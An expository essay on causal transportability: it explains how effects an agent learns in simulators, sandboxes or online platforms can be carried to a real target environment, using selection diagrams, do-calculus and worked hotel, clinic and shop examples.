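# When Causal Knowledge Learned in Simulations, Sandboxes and Platforms Transfers to the Real World

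## Learning what actions do, and using it somewhere else

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what actions do, such as that braking slows a car or that lowering a hotel's room rate brings in more guests. People and machines get much of it by trying things out, often somewhere other than where they intend to use it. A robot practises walking in a physics simulation before its makers try it near real stairs. A drug company tests a pill on volunteers before selling it to other patients. A language model, which is a program that produces text and can also operate software, works through invented office tasks before a company connects it to a real inbox. Each case has a source environment, where an agent (any person, firm or program that chooses actions based on what it observes) acted and learned, and a target environment, where somebody wants to use that knowledge. Because the two environments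 differ, the problem is to tell when knowledge from the source justifies a plan in the target.

Several fields study when knowledge of an action's effects in one setting applies in another. Statisticians and economists call this external validity, roboticists call it the sim-to-real gap, and computer scientists who study causation call it transportability. All of them start from the difference between observing what happens and acting to change it.

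### Seeing and doing

High demand fills hotel rooms and also leads managers to raise prices. Someone who looked only at past prices and bookings would see the two rise together, and might conclude that raising the price fills rooms. The economist Susan Athey uses this example in an interview with Klotz, in *The Perils of Applying AI Prediction to Complex Decisions*. Demand is a confounder, a common cause of the action (setting the price) and the outcome (bookings), and the misleading correlation it produces is called confounding.

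Good records alone do not remove the problem. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* covers about 60,000 bookings at nine European hotels over some 14 months, and its solution relies on the managers' delay in updating prices. A pricing program recommended new rates as demand shifted, and the managers followed the recommendations closely but late. Demand had already shifted by the time a manager changed the price, so bookings just before and just after the change differ mainly because of the price. These comparisons, refined with a statistical model because bookings at a single hotel are sparse, showed that higher prices reduce bookings, as one would expect.

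P(y|x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where the variable X happened to have the value x. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x, whatever value it would otherwise have had. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates the difference with visits to the doctor. People who visit a doctor are often ill, so P(illness|visit) is high. Sending a random person to the doctor does not make that person ill, so P(illness|do(visit)) is the ordinary rate of illness. A planner needs knowledge of P(y|do(x)), which is called interventional knowledge.

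### Mechanisms, diagrams and the do-operator

A structural causal model makes this exact. As Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it, the model has a set of background variables that it does not explain, a set of variables that it does explain, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background. Each function is a mechanism: the process that determines a variable's value from its direct causes. For the hotel there are three, with the letter u standing for background influences such as the weather:

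```
demand     = f1(u1)
price      = f2(demand, u2)
rooms sold = f3(demand, price, u3)
```

A causal diagram shows which variables directly affect which others. Here, arrows run from demand to price, from demand to rooms sold, and from price to rooms sold. A two-headed arrow joins any two variables that share an unrecorded background cause. The diagram leaves out the shape of the functions, so many different models fit it.

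The operator do(price = 150) replaces the second equation with "price = 150" and leaves the other two unchanged. This removes the arrow from demand to price in the diagram. P(y|do(x)) is the distribution of outcomes in the altered model. The method requires the other mechanisms to stay the same, so guests must respond to a price of 150 in the same way whether a manager chose it or an experimenter imposed it.

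*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where observing which patients recover and experimentally assigning treatments lead to opposite conclusions about which treatment is better. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if younger than 0.4. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if younger than 0.4 − Δ, which is 0.3 if we take Δ = 0.1.

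| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients whose doctor chose it | 0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery if every patient received it | 40% | 30% |

Treatment 0 looks useless because the doctors give it only to patients too old to recover on either treatment. The 37.5% is the fraction of patients who recover (0.3) divided by the fraction who received treatment 1 (0.8). More records from the same doctors would only make the numbers in the top row more precise.

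### An agent's own actions as experiments

Now suppose that a program assigns the treatments without knowing the patients' ages. It follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what an agent observes. This policy replaces the doctors' mechanism, so age no longer influences who gets which treatment. The program can therefore get the bottom row of the table directly from its results. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that under any policy an agent carries out itself, no unmeasured confounder links its actions to the outcomes, because the agent observed everything that went into each choice.

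Schulte and Poupart make the same argument for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. In their example, a hockey player's injury affects both whether the player shoots and whether the shot goes in. The player knows about the injury and can allow for it, but a coach who doesn't know about it and learns from the player's record will misjudge the effect of shooting. Learning from other people's records is safe when the learner sees everything the original decision-maker used, as in the board game Go, where nothing on the board is hidden. It can fail when a driving program learns from human drivers who braked in response to tail lights that are missing from the program's data.

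The argument holds only if the agent records its reasons for acting. If a pricing program raises rates when it sees a surge of searches but logs only prices and bookings, its data are confounded in the same way as the hotel manager's. Choosing at random avoids this problem because there are no reasons to record. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) describes a randomized trial as one in which the researcher controls which units get which treatment, and the assignment does not depend on any characteristic of the units, observed or not. The statistician Ronald Fisher came to the idea through farming. Farmers tended to put pesticide on their best land, so the treated plots gave better harvests for reasons that had little to do with the pesticide. To avoid this, Fisher chose at random which plots to treat.

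Bareinboim and colleagues treat the trial as an algorithm: choose actions at random for N rounds, then commit to whichever did best. The random rounds have a cost, and the usual measure of it is regret, the gap between what an agent's choices achieve and what the best possible policy would have achieved. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains it as the price of not knowing the best option in advance. Over T rounds, with x* the best action and x_t the action in round t,

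regret = T · E[Y|do(x*)] − Σ E[Y|do(x_t)],

where E is the expected outcome and the sum runs over all rounds. In the clinic, a trial that splits 1,000 patients evenly costs 50 expected recoveries, one tenth of a recovery for each of the 500 people on the worse treatment. A shorter trial costs less but is likelier to pick the wrong treatment for everyone who comes later.

An agent can still learn from passive data how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent only to imitate recordings of an expert, who first intervened on each of five linked variables and then used the results to push one of them as high as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in the recordings but strongly influenced it in the test, where the agent was free to intervene. The agent found the link and earned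 close to the best possible reward. Follow-up tests showed that it still had to intervene in the new system because observing it was not enough. A language model trained only to predict text also applied such strategies to new cases, provided that its prompt contained worked examples with explanations.

### Internal and external validity

A trial in the clinic establishes which treatment works better for that clinic's patients. A study's ability to estimate causal effects within the population it studied is called internal validity. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, settings, treatments or outcomes. The economist Charles Manski, quoted by Pearl and Bareinboim, defines external validity more strictly. He requires outcomes in the treated group to have the same distribution as the outcomes of an actual programme.

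Randomization almost guarantees that a well-run trial has internal validity. The main exception is interference, where treating one unit changes the outcome for another, as when one hotel's discount draws guests away from the hotel next door. Randomization does not ensure external validity, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains depends on how the units came into the study. Trials on people usually need consent, and Athey and Imbens point out that those who agree need not resemble those who refuse.

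Methodologists disagree about whether internal validity takes priority over external validity. A long tradition that includes Fisher holds that a study without internal validity has little value, and Athey and Imbens agree. Manski gives neither priority. The economist Angus Deaton denies that randomized experiments have any special status as evidence, though he grants that non-experimental results are no easier to apply elsewhere. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, say that an unbiased estimate for a target population needs both kinds of validity. Randomized data are often unrepresentative of the target population, while observational data may represent it better but be confounded. Requiring both kinds seems right for an agent choosing a plan, since a failure of either can lead it to choose the wrong one.

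### What is real in a simulator, a sandbox and a platform

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment as a set of states and permitted actions, with rules for how each action changes the state, what the agent observes and what reward it receives. Any of these parts can be real or a stand-in. Developers use stand-ins because real interaction costs money, can hurt people and exposes private data, and because they can't rerun a failed real-world action from the same starting point. *Agent-World* (2026) adds that real online services often restrict access.

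A simulator replaces real mechanisms with stand-ins, which are either rules someone wrote in code or neural networks trained on data. For instance, a second language model may play a customer. An agent in a simulator can run nearly ideal experiments, repeating an action from an identical starting state as many times as needed. But it learns what actions do in the program, so if the simulator's rule for friction is wrong, the agent learns the wrong rule very accurately. Some engineers randomly vary the simulator's settings during training, a practice called domain randomization, so that the agent's policy does not depend on any single version of the rules.

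A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Much of the software inside is often real. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes one form, a virtual computer for a language model to use. A command that deletes a file there would also delete it on an office computer, so the agent can learn exactly what the command does to a computer. But no colleague needs the file, emails reach nobody, and payments move no money, so the agent learns nothing about how colleagues or customers would respond. Builders often fill this gap with invented data and users, which puts a simulator inside the sandbox. *Agent-World* starts from descriptions of real online tools and builds matching databases and working tools around them.

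A platform is an online service with real users, on which an agent can try actions and measure the results. In the standard experiment, the A/B test, a company compares two versions of its website during a testing phase and then uses the better one for a much bigger audience (*Learning the distribution with largest mean*, 2017). The responses are real, but they come only from the people who happened to visit. In the interview with Klotz, Athey notes that people who type "eBay" into a search engine were very likely going to eBay anyway, so an advertisement can look effective with them while changing nothing. Even a randomized test on those people would be a poor guide to the advertisement's effect on someone who has never heard of the site. A platform also limits the agent to a few kinds of action, such as changing a price, a headline or the order of a list, while most plans in the outside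 world involve much more. Slow outcomes make testing harder too. Athey says that if the result of a decision takes six months to appear, testing takes years.

### The question, stated precisely

P denotes probabilities in the source and P* denotes probabilities in the target. The agent has acted in the source and knows P(y|do(x)) for the actions available there. It may also have passive observations of the target and beliefs about which mechanisms the two environments share. It must rank several plans by P*(y|do(x)), their results in the target, before trying any of them there. Its regret in the target is the gap in results between the plan it picks and the best plan available there. This regret can be large even for a policy that has none in the source.

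Ranking two treatments requires less knowledge than predicting their exact effects. In the clinic example with Δ = 0.1, suppose every patient in a second town is older than 0.4. Nobody there recovers on either treatment, so treatment 0 loses its ten-point advantage even though the biology is the same. A different mix of ages can shrink or enlarge that advantage, but it can never put treatment 1 ahead, because anyone who recovers on treatment 1 would also have recovered on treatment 0. In a third town with a different strain of the disease, the mechanism of recovery has changed. Treatment 1 may be better there, and no number of further trials in the first clinic would reveal it.

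Pearl and Bareinboim observe that nothing can transfer to a target that differs arbitrarily from the source, and that the older literature on external validity mostly lists ways a transfer might go wrong. They look instead for assumptions that would justify the transfer if they were true. To state these assumptions, they add markers called selection nodes to the causal diagram. Each node marks a mechanism that may differ between the source and the target. An agent ranking plans then needs to know which assumptions about shared mechanisms, combined with which data from the source and the target, are enough to rank the plans correctly, and how to check those assumptions without trying the plans.

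## Selection diagrams and the formal test for transporting an effect

Methodologists call the ways a transfer can go wrong threats to validity. Pearl and Bareinboim, who call their own assumptions licences to transport, offer three reasons why researchers have published many threats but few licences. A researcher who lists threats looks prudent, while one who proposes a licence seems to vouch for it. Stating an assumption explicitly also prompts people to look for cases where it fails. Finally, anyone can describe a threat with plain English and an anecdote, but stating a licence requires a formal language for exactly what two environments share. Causal diagrams provide most of that language, with selection nodes added to complete it. The theory developed around medical trials, but in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) also aim to cover robots trained in simulated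 environments.

### Marking where two environments may differ

The theory starts from a source and a target with the same variables and the same causal diagram G. The same arrows hold in both, but the functions behind the arrows may differ in any way at all. A selection diagram contains every arrow of G. It also has a selection node S_i pointing at the variable V_i wherever one of these inequalities might hold:

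```
f_i ≠ f_i*     or     P(u_i) ≠ P*(u_i)
```

A selection node pointing to V_i means that the function that determines V_i, or the distribution of the background influences on it, might differ between the two environments. Including the node allows for a difference without asserting one, but leaving it out asserts that the mechanism is the same in both. An analyst who knows of no shared mechanism has to put a selection node on every variable, and then experiments in the source are no help with the target.

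Moving from source to target now amounts to changing the value of S, which the notation treats like any other variable:

```
P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s*)
```

The agent has passive observations of the source, the results of experiments in the source, and passive observations of the target. The effect P*(y|do(x)) is transportable if all models that fit the selection diagram and this information give the same value for the effect. A transport formula computes that value from the information. If two such models give different values, no formula exists. The definition assumes that the agent knows the probabilities exactly, so errors from small samples are a separate problem.

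### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the theory with a trial in Los Angeles that measured the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y. Health officials in New York want to know the effect there without running their own trial.

In the simplest version, Z is age. The trial measured the effect at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the officials can take the results for each age and weight them by New York's ages:

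```
P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · P*(z)
```

Demographers have reweighted figures this way for more than a century, and they call the method standardization. Pearl and Bareinboim ask what makes it valid, and they show the difficulty by changing what Z stands for.

Suppose that neither city recorded age. They recorded proficiency in the language, which goes with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Proficiency scores differ between the cities, and there are two possible reasons. New Yorkers may be older, or they may be the same age as people in Los Angeles and have learned the language sooner. If they only learned it sooner, the officials should ignore the difference and carry the Los Angeles result over unchanged:

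```
P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))
```

The effect in New York depends on why proficiency scores there differ from those in Los Angeles. In an invented example, the treatment raises recovery by 10 points in younger people and 30 points in older people. Half the people in Los Angeles are older, and all of them score high on proficiency, while none of the younger people do. The trial there finds a gain of 30 points among high scorers, 10 among low scorers and 20 overall. In New York, 80% of people score high. If that is because 80% of them are older, the gain there will be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points. If half are older, as in Los Angeles, and 60% of younger people also score high, the gain will be 20 points. Reweighting the trial results by proficiency gives 26 points in both cases, which is correct only in the first.

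New York's records may not show which case is true. If nobody there has had the treatment yet, and untreated people recover equally often at every age, both versions of New York produce the same records. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that, more generally, any joint distribution of treatment, outcome and Z that could arise when Z is a proxy for age could also arise when Z is age itself. Identical data can therefore require different formulas, and collecting more of the same data will not show which is right, so the officials need to know why the two cities differ.

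In another variation, Z is a biomarker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome, as a drug might act on heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol. The cities differ in how strongly the biomarker responds to the drug. Reweighting by how common each biomarker level is in New York would now be wrong, because the drug itself changes those levels. The right weights are the levels found among New Yorkers who take the drug:

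```
P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · P*(z|x)
```

Suppose 70% of treated patients recover if their cholesterol falls, and 40% recover if it doesn't. If it falls in 60% of treated patients in Los Angeles, 58% of them recover. If it falls in only 30% of those in New York, the formula gives 49%. This result is valid only if New Yorkers who take the drug don't differ from other New Yorkers in anything else that affects cholesterol. If health-conscious people tend to seek out the drug and also eat better, P*(z|x) mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of diet, and a different formula is needed.

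### The three rules of do-calculus

Intuition was enough for these examples, but it fails in diagrams with seven or eight variables. Pearl's do-calculus (1995) replaces it with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule applies when certain variables are independent of each other, which the analyst checks in the diagram.

A path is any chain of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path if at least one of the variable's two arrows on it points outward. For example, if weather affects bookings only through demand, knowing the demand blocks the path from weather to bookings. A collider is a variable with both of the path's arrows pointing into it, and it blocks the path unless its value, or the value of something it affects, is known. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but someone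 who learns that at least one coin came up tails and then sees heads on the first knows that the second is tails. If a set of known variables blocks every path between two others, those two are independent given the set.

Rule 1 allows the analyst to drop an observation:

```
P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w)
```

It applies if X and W block every path between Z and Y after do(x) removes the arrows into X. For example, someone who sets a hotel's price and knows the demand can ignore the weather.

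Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

```
P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w)
```

Here the analyst deletes the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z, and again checks that X and W block every path between Z and Y. With the arrows out of Z gone, any remaining connection comes from confounding. If no connection remains, setting Z and observing Z lead to the same prediction for Y. In the hotel example, if past records include demand, splitting them by demand shows the correct effect of price.

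Rule 3 drops an action:

```
P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w)
```

This time we delete the arrows into X and Z, except those into any variable in Z that affects something in W. If X and W then block every path between Z and Y, setting Z has no effect on Y. For example, changing the number of rooms sold today has no effect on today's weather.

To transport an effect, the analyst starts from P(y|do(x), s*) and applies the rules until S appears only in terms that have no do-operator. Terms without S can come from experiments in the source, and terms without a do-operator can come from watching the target. For the age example the derivation takes three steps:

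```
P(y|do(x), s*) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z, s*) · P(z|do(x), s*)
               = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · P(z|do(x), s*)         Rule 1
               = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · P*(z)                  Rule 3
```

The first line splits the population by age. Rule 1 then removes S from the first term because the cities differ only in their age distributions, so knowing a person's age makes the city irrelevant. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second term because a treatment cannot change anyone's age.

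The derivation depends mainly on the step that uses Rule 1, which requires a set of variables Z to be S-admissible. This means that Z and X together block every path from the selection nodes to Y after the arrows into X are deleted. The reweighting formula is correct whenever the agent can observe an S-admissible set that the action doesn't affect. Language proficiency fails this test when the cities differ in how people learn the language. Proficiency is then a collider between the selection node and age, so splitting people by proficiency opens a path from city through age to the outcome. Leaving proficiency out keeps that path blocked, which is why the unadjusted result was right.

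The test also shows that a hidden cause shared by treatment and outcome doesn't prevent transport, because the trial assigned the treatment at random. Differences in who usually gets the treatment don't matter either, so the analyst can ignore any selection node that points only at X. But a hidden cause shared by Z and the outcome can invalidate the reweighting, because Z is then a collider between that cause and the selection node.

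### A simulated shop and a real one

Imagine an agent that learns to run a shop in a simulator and now has to decide whether the real shop should offer a discount. Half of the simulated customers are price-sensitive. Records from the real shop indicate that only 20% of its customers are. The agent has offered and withheld the discount at random many times in the simulator, so it knows these purchase rates almost exactly:

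| | Price-sensitive customers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| With the discount | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Without the discount | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gain | 30 points | 2 points |

If the two shops differ only in their mix of customers, the selection node points at price sensitivity, and price sensitivity is S-admissible. The agent can keep the rates and change the weights:

```
Simulator    with:     0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.400
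             without:  0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.240
             gain:     16 points

Real shop    with:     0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.280
             without:  0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.204
             gain:     7.6 points
```

An agent that applied the simulator's result unchanged would expect a rise of 16 points, more than twice the real rise of 7.6. The larger rise might cover the cost of a discount when the smaller one would not. To correct the estimate, the agent needed only one fact about the real shop, which it could get without offering anyone a discount.

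However, the 20% must refer to the same trait that governs purchases in the simulator. If the shop counts anyone who uses coupons as price-sensitive, and coupons are easier to find in one environment than in the other, then coupon use is a proxy in the same way that language proficiency was.

### When a programmer wrote the rule for the outcome

So far the agent has assumed that price-sensitive customers buy at the same rates in the simulator as in the real shop. But a programmer set the simulator's 0.60. If that number was a guess, the purchase mechanism may differ between the two, and a selection node has to point at the purchase. Then no set of other variables can be S-admissible, because no variable lies between the selection node and the outcome to block the path.

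Suppose real price-sensitive customers buy at 0.35 with the discount, and the other three rates are correct. The gain in the real shop is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 points. The simulator's data would be the same, and reweighting can't help, because any set of weights averages a gain of 30 points with a gain of 2 and so gives an answer between 2 and 30. The true gain could be below 2, or negative if real customers take a discount as a sign of poor quality.

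The agent might use the real shop's records. If staff gave out past discounts in a way that had nothing to do with customers' readiness to buy, the records are as good as an experiment, and P*(y|do(x)) = P*(y|x). Pearl and Bareinboim call such an effect trivially transportable, because observing the target is enough to estimate it. The shop has no such records for a plan it has never tried.

If staff chose whom to offer the discount for reasons nobody wrote down, the effect is not transportable at all. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this by constructing two models that agree on everything the agent could know. Their construction fits the shop. Customers come in two hidden types, equally common, and staff have always offered the discount to every customer of type 1 and to nobody else. The simulator follows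 the same habit when left alone, and in it customers buy only when the offer is wrong for their type, meaning a discount for type 0 or none for type 1. Now consider two accounts of the real shop:

- Customers buy only when the offer is right for their type.
- Customers always buy, whatever the offer.

Past offers always suited the customer's type, so under both accounts every past customer bought something. Both accounts also share the same simulator, so they predict the same result for every experiment the agent could run there. But if the shop offered the discount to everyone, half the customers would buy under the first account and all of them would under the second. No statistical method can distinguish the two accounts using this evidence, but a short randomized trial in the real shop could.

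### A test that always gives the right answer

Bareinboim and Pearl call the diagram behind this proof the s-bow arc. It is the smallest diagram that blocks transport, and it consists of an action, an outcome, a hidden common cause of the two, and a selection node on the outcome. In larger diagrams, the same obstacle can occur further upstream. Suppose a discount brings people into the shop and visits lead to purchases. A selection node on visits, together with a hidden common cause of discounts and visits, prevents transport even if visits lead to purchases in exactly the same way in both environments. If an agent can set every direct cause of the outcome at once, the effect of doing so is transportable whenever no selection node points at the outcome.

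Other diagrams look hopeless and are not. Pearl and Bareinboim analyse one with seven variables and two mechanisms that may differ, and they derive this formula:

```
P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) · Σ_w P*(z|w) · Σ_t P(w|do(x), t) · P*(t)
```

The two terms with do(x) come from experiments in the source, and the two starred terms on the right come from observing the target. Two of the seven variables, U and V, do not appear in the formula, so nobody needs to measure them. Since the derivation uses only the diagram, an agent can do it before collecting any data and then collect only the data the formula requires.

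Pearl and Bareinboim's first procedure for finding transport formulas produced only correct ones, but it missed some effects that are transportable. In 2012 Bareinboim and Pearl gave a necessary and sufficient condition, and their longer 2013 article contains the proofs. An effect fails to transport exactly when the diagram contains a structure called an s-hedge. An s-hedge has two nested groups of variables, drawn from the outcome and the variables upstream of it. Hidden common causes connect the variables within each group, only the larger group includes the action, and a selection node points into the smaller group. In the s-bow arc, the larger group is the action and the outcome, and the smaller group is the outcome alone.

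Their algorithm, sID, looks for this structure by breaking the effect into pieces, one for each group of variables linked by hidden causes. For each piece, it checks whether the source result carries over unchanged and whether observations of the target are enough on their own. If both checks fail, it divides the piece further where it can. It returns either a transport formula or the s-hedge that rules one out. Bareinboim and Pearl also prove that the three rules of do-calculus are complete for this task, so if no sequence of rules leads to a formula, none exists.

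A negative answer means that the assumptions in the diagram are not enough to transport the effect. Those assumptions don't restrict the shape of the functions. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might change the effect of any other. Someone who also assumes, for instance, that a discount never puts anyone off buying may be able to transport effects that fail the test.

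### Fewer experiments, or several sources

The original theory lets the agent run any experiment it likes in the source, but platforms rule many experiments out, and some variables are beyond anyone's direct control. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Transportability with Limited Experiments*, take the effect of cholesterol on heart failure. Researchers can't assign people a cholesterol level, but they can assign them a diet. Suppose diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, and no hidden cause acts on both cholesterol and the heart. Then

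```
P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|x, do(z)),
```

where x is the cholesterol level, z the diet and y heart failure. The researchers randomize diets in the source and compare people who end up with different cholesterol levels on the same diet. The result holds in the target even if people there usually eat differently. As with unrestricted experiments, the paper gives a complete test and an algorithm for finding the formula.

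An agent may also have learned in several source environments, each of them wrong about something different. The usual way to combine studies is meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of their results. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, complains that this means "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". The alternative is to take from each study only the mechanism that it shares with the target. In *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) give an example with a drug that acts on survival through a biomarker. In source a, the biomarker responds to the drug as it does in the target, but survival may depend on the biomarker differently. In source b it is the other way round. Neither source alone yields the effect, but the two together do:

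```
P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P_a(z|do(x)) · P_b(y|do(z))
```

Suppose the drug lowers the biomarker in 70% of patients in source a, and in source b 90% of patients with a lowered biomarker survive, compared with 50% of those without. Survival under the drug in the target is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Two flawed simulators can be combined in the same way if one is realistic about how advertising brings people to a shop and the other about what visitors then buy. Averaging their predictions would instead mix the errors of both.

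The most general version combines these extensions, with several sources that each allow different experiments. Bareinboim and Pearl, in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, show that whether an effect can be transported may depend on which source each experiment is run in. In one pair of diagrams, an experiment on one variable in the first source and on another variable in the second source is enough, although running both experiments in a single source would not be. In another pair the reverse is true, and the agent must be able to set both variables in the same source. They prove that do-calculus is complete for this version too.

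### Where the diagram comes from

All these results assume that the selection diagram is known. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing which mechanisms two environments share is harder than knowing the causal diagram of either one, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has such knowledge about real populations. A programmer can read a simulator's causal diagram off its code, but the code contains no information about where reality differs from the simulator.

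Data from the target can expose some mistakes. If the real shop has never offered a discount, its records show how often each kind of customer buys without one. The agent's reweighting assumed these rates were 0.30 for price-sensitive customers and 0.18 for the rest. If the records show 0.20 for the price-sensitive customers, the assumption was false, and a selection node belongs on the purchase. But a match would support only the assumed rates without a discount. The rates with the discount, which the plan depends on, could still be wrong.

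Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, object that S-admissibility is too strict. It requires outcomes within each group to match between the two populations both with and without the treatment, whereas clinical researchers have traditionally assumed only that the size of the effect carries over. An agent that found the 0.20 could do the same, but it would have to decide how to measure size. The discount's effect on price-sensitive customers in the simulator can be described as doubling purchases, which would give 0.40 in the real shop, as adding 30 points, which would give 0.50, or as persuading three sevenths of those who would otherwise not have bought, which would give 0.54. Huitfeldt and colleagues favour the last kind of measure for treatments that make an outcome more common, provided that the treatment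 never prevents the outcome and that the hidden traits that determine who responds are equally common in both populations. They concede that the literature contains few worked-out mechanisms that would keep any such measure constant. So their approach needs less agreement between the two environments, but choosing one of the three numbers still requires an argument from outside the data.

Simulators leave things out, so the assumption of a shared diagram is especially hard for them to meet. A real rival shop may respond to a discount by cutting its own prices, while the simulator may have no rival. Bareinboim and Pearl allow for some such differences. As long as the arrows form no loops, the analyst can draw the target's diagram, including the rival, and put a selection node on every variable whose mechanism differs in the source. But real purchases depend on the rival's price and simulated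 purchases don't, so a selection node must point at the purchase. Leaving out a cause of the outcome therefore has the same consequence as writing the wrong rule for the outcome.

The problem is smaller if the simulator includes the rival's price, customers respond to it realistically, and only the rule for how the rival reacts is wrong. The selection node then points at the rival's price, which sits between the discount and the purchase, as the biomarker did between the drug and the outcome. If the real shop has offered discounts before, and nothing hidden influenced both those discounts and the rival's prices, the agent can replace the simulated reaction with the recorded one. A builder who expects a simulator to get something wrong does better to include it as a variable with a crude rule than to leave it out.

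Recent work relaxes the demand for a complete and correct diagram. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to look for S-admissible sets without a given diagram. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, work out which actions are still worth trying when observations have narrowed the diagram only to a family of candidates. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, keep the shared diagram and the known list of differing mechanisms but replace the yes-or-no verdict with an interval. The user states how far the differing mechanisms could have shifted, and the method computes an interval that must contain the effect in every target within that distance. It works for effects that the classical test rejects, and also when the agent has no data from the target. In their tests on synthetic models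 and one ecological dataset, the interval contained the true effect whenever the stated distance was large enough to cover the real shift.

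## Choosing a plan when the effect cannot be transported exactly

A shop deciding whether to offer a discount needs to know only which price earns more. *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) makes the general point that only the sign of the average effect matters when choosing between two treatments. An agent may therefore be able to choose correctly even when no transport formula gives the size of the effect.

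Suppose the shop earns 10 on each full-price sale and 7 on each discounted one. With the simulator's purchase rates, the average profit per customer is:

| | Price-sensitive customers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| With the discount | 0.60 × 7 = 4.2 | 0.20 × 7 = 1.4 |
| Without the discount | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 |
| Gain from the discount | +1.2 | −0.4 |

If q is the share of customers who are price-sensitive, then

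```
gain = 1.2q − 0.4(1 − q) = 1.6q − 0.4
```

and the discount wins when q is above 25%. In the simulator, where q is 50%, it gains 0.40 per customer. In the real shop, where q is 20%, it loses 0.08, even though it raises sales in both places. An agent that copied the simulator's best plan would choose wrongly. But a rough survey could be enough to choose correctly. If it placed q somewhere between 30% and 60%, the discount would win throughout that range, although the gain could be anything from 0.08 to 0.56.

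Errors in the purchase rates can matter more. Suppose q is 50% in the real shop too, but real customers buy less often with the discount than the simulator predicts, by an amount e, and more often at full price by the same amount. Then

```
gain = 7 × (0.40 − e) − 10 × (0.24 + e) = 0.4 − 17e
```

and the choice reverses once e exceeds 0.4/17, or about 2.4 percentage points. A programmer who guessed the rates would be lucky to get that close. If the simulator instead underestimates both rates by e, the gain is 0.4 − 3e, and the choice survives an error of up to 13 points. A simulator that errs in the same direction for every plan can still rank the plans correctly.

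The share q doesn't matter if the shop can recognise price-sensitive customers and offer the discount only to them. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, state the general rule that the best action in each situation stays the same if only the mix of situations differs between source and target. They add that an agent may still have too little data on situations that are rare in the source but common in the target.

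### When the range allows either answer

If the survey places q between 15% and 45%, either plan could be better, so the shop needs a rule for choosing between them.

One rule is to pick the plan with the best worst-case profit. Both plans do worst at q = 15%, where the discount earns 1.82 per customer and full price earns 1.98, so this rule picks full price. Another rule is to pick the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. The discount's regret is at most 0.16, at q = 15%, and full price's is at most 0.32, at q = 45%, so this rule picks the discount. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2022) derives optimal ways to apply both kinds of rule when the agent must also estimate the range from limited data. The two rules express different attitudes to risk, and causal theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

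The shop can also split its customers. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) treats the decision as a number between 0 and 1, which can be the proportion of people treated. Offering the discount to two thirds of customers limits the regret to about 0.11, whatever q is. If the shop picks those customers at random, the split is also an experiment that will show which plan is better.

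### Computing bounds from data and a diagram

Suppose staff have offered the discount to 80% of real customers for reasons nobody wrote down, and 45% of those customers, or 36% of all customers, bought something. Nobody knows how the remaining 20% would have responded to the offer, so if everyone got the discount, between 36% and 56% would buy, for a profit of 2.52 to 3.92 per customer. Suppose also that q is 50% and the simulator's full-price rates are right, so that charging full price earns 2.40 per customer. The discount is then more profitable by between 0.12 and 1.52 per customer.

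*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) extends this kind of reasoning to any selection diagram. In that paper, a target quantity is partially transportable if the source data and the diagram imply a limit on it that holds in every model consistent with both. The most useful limit is tight, meaning that some consistent model reaches it.

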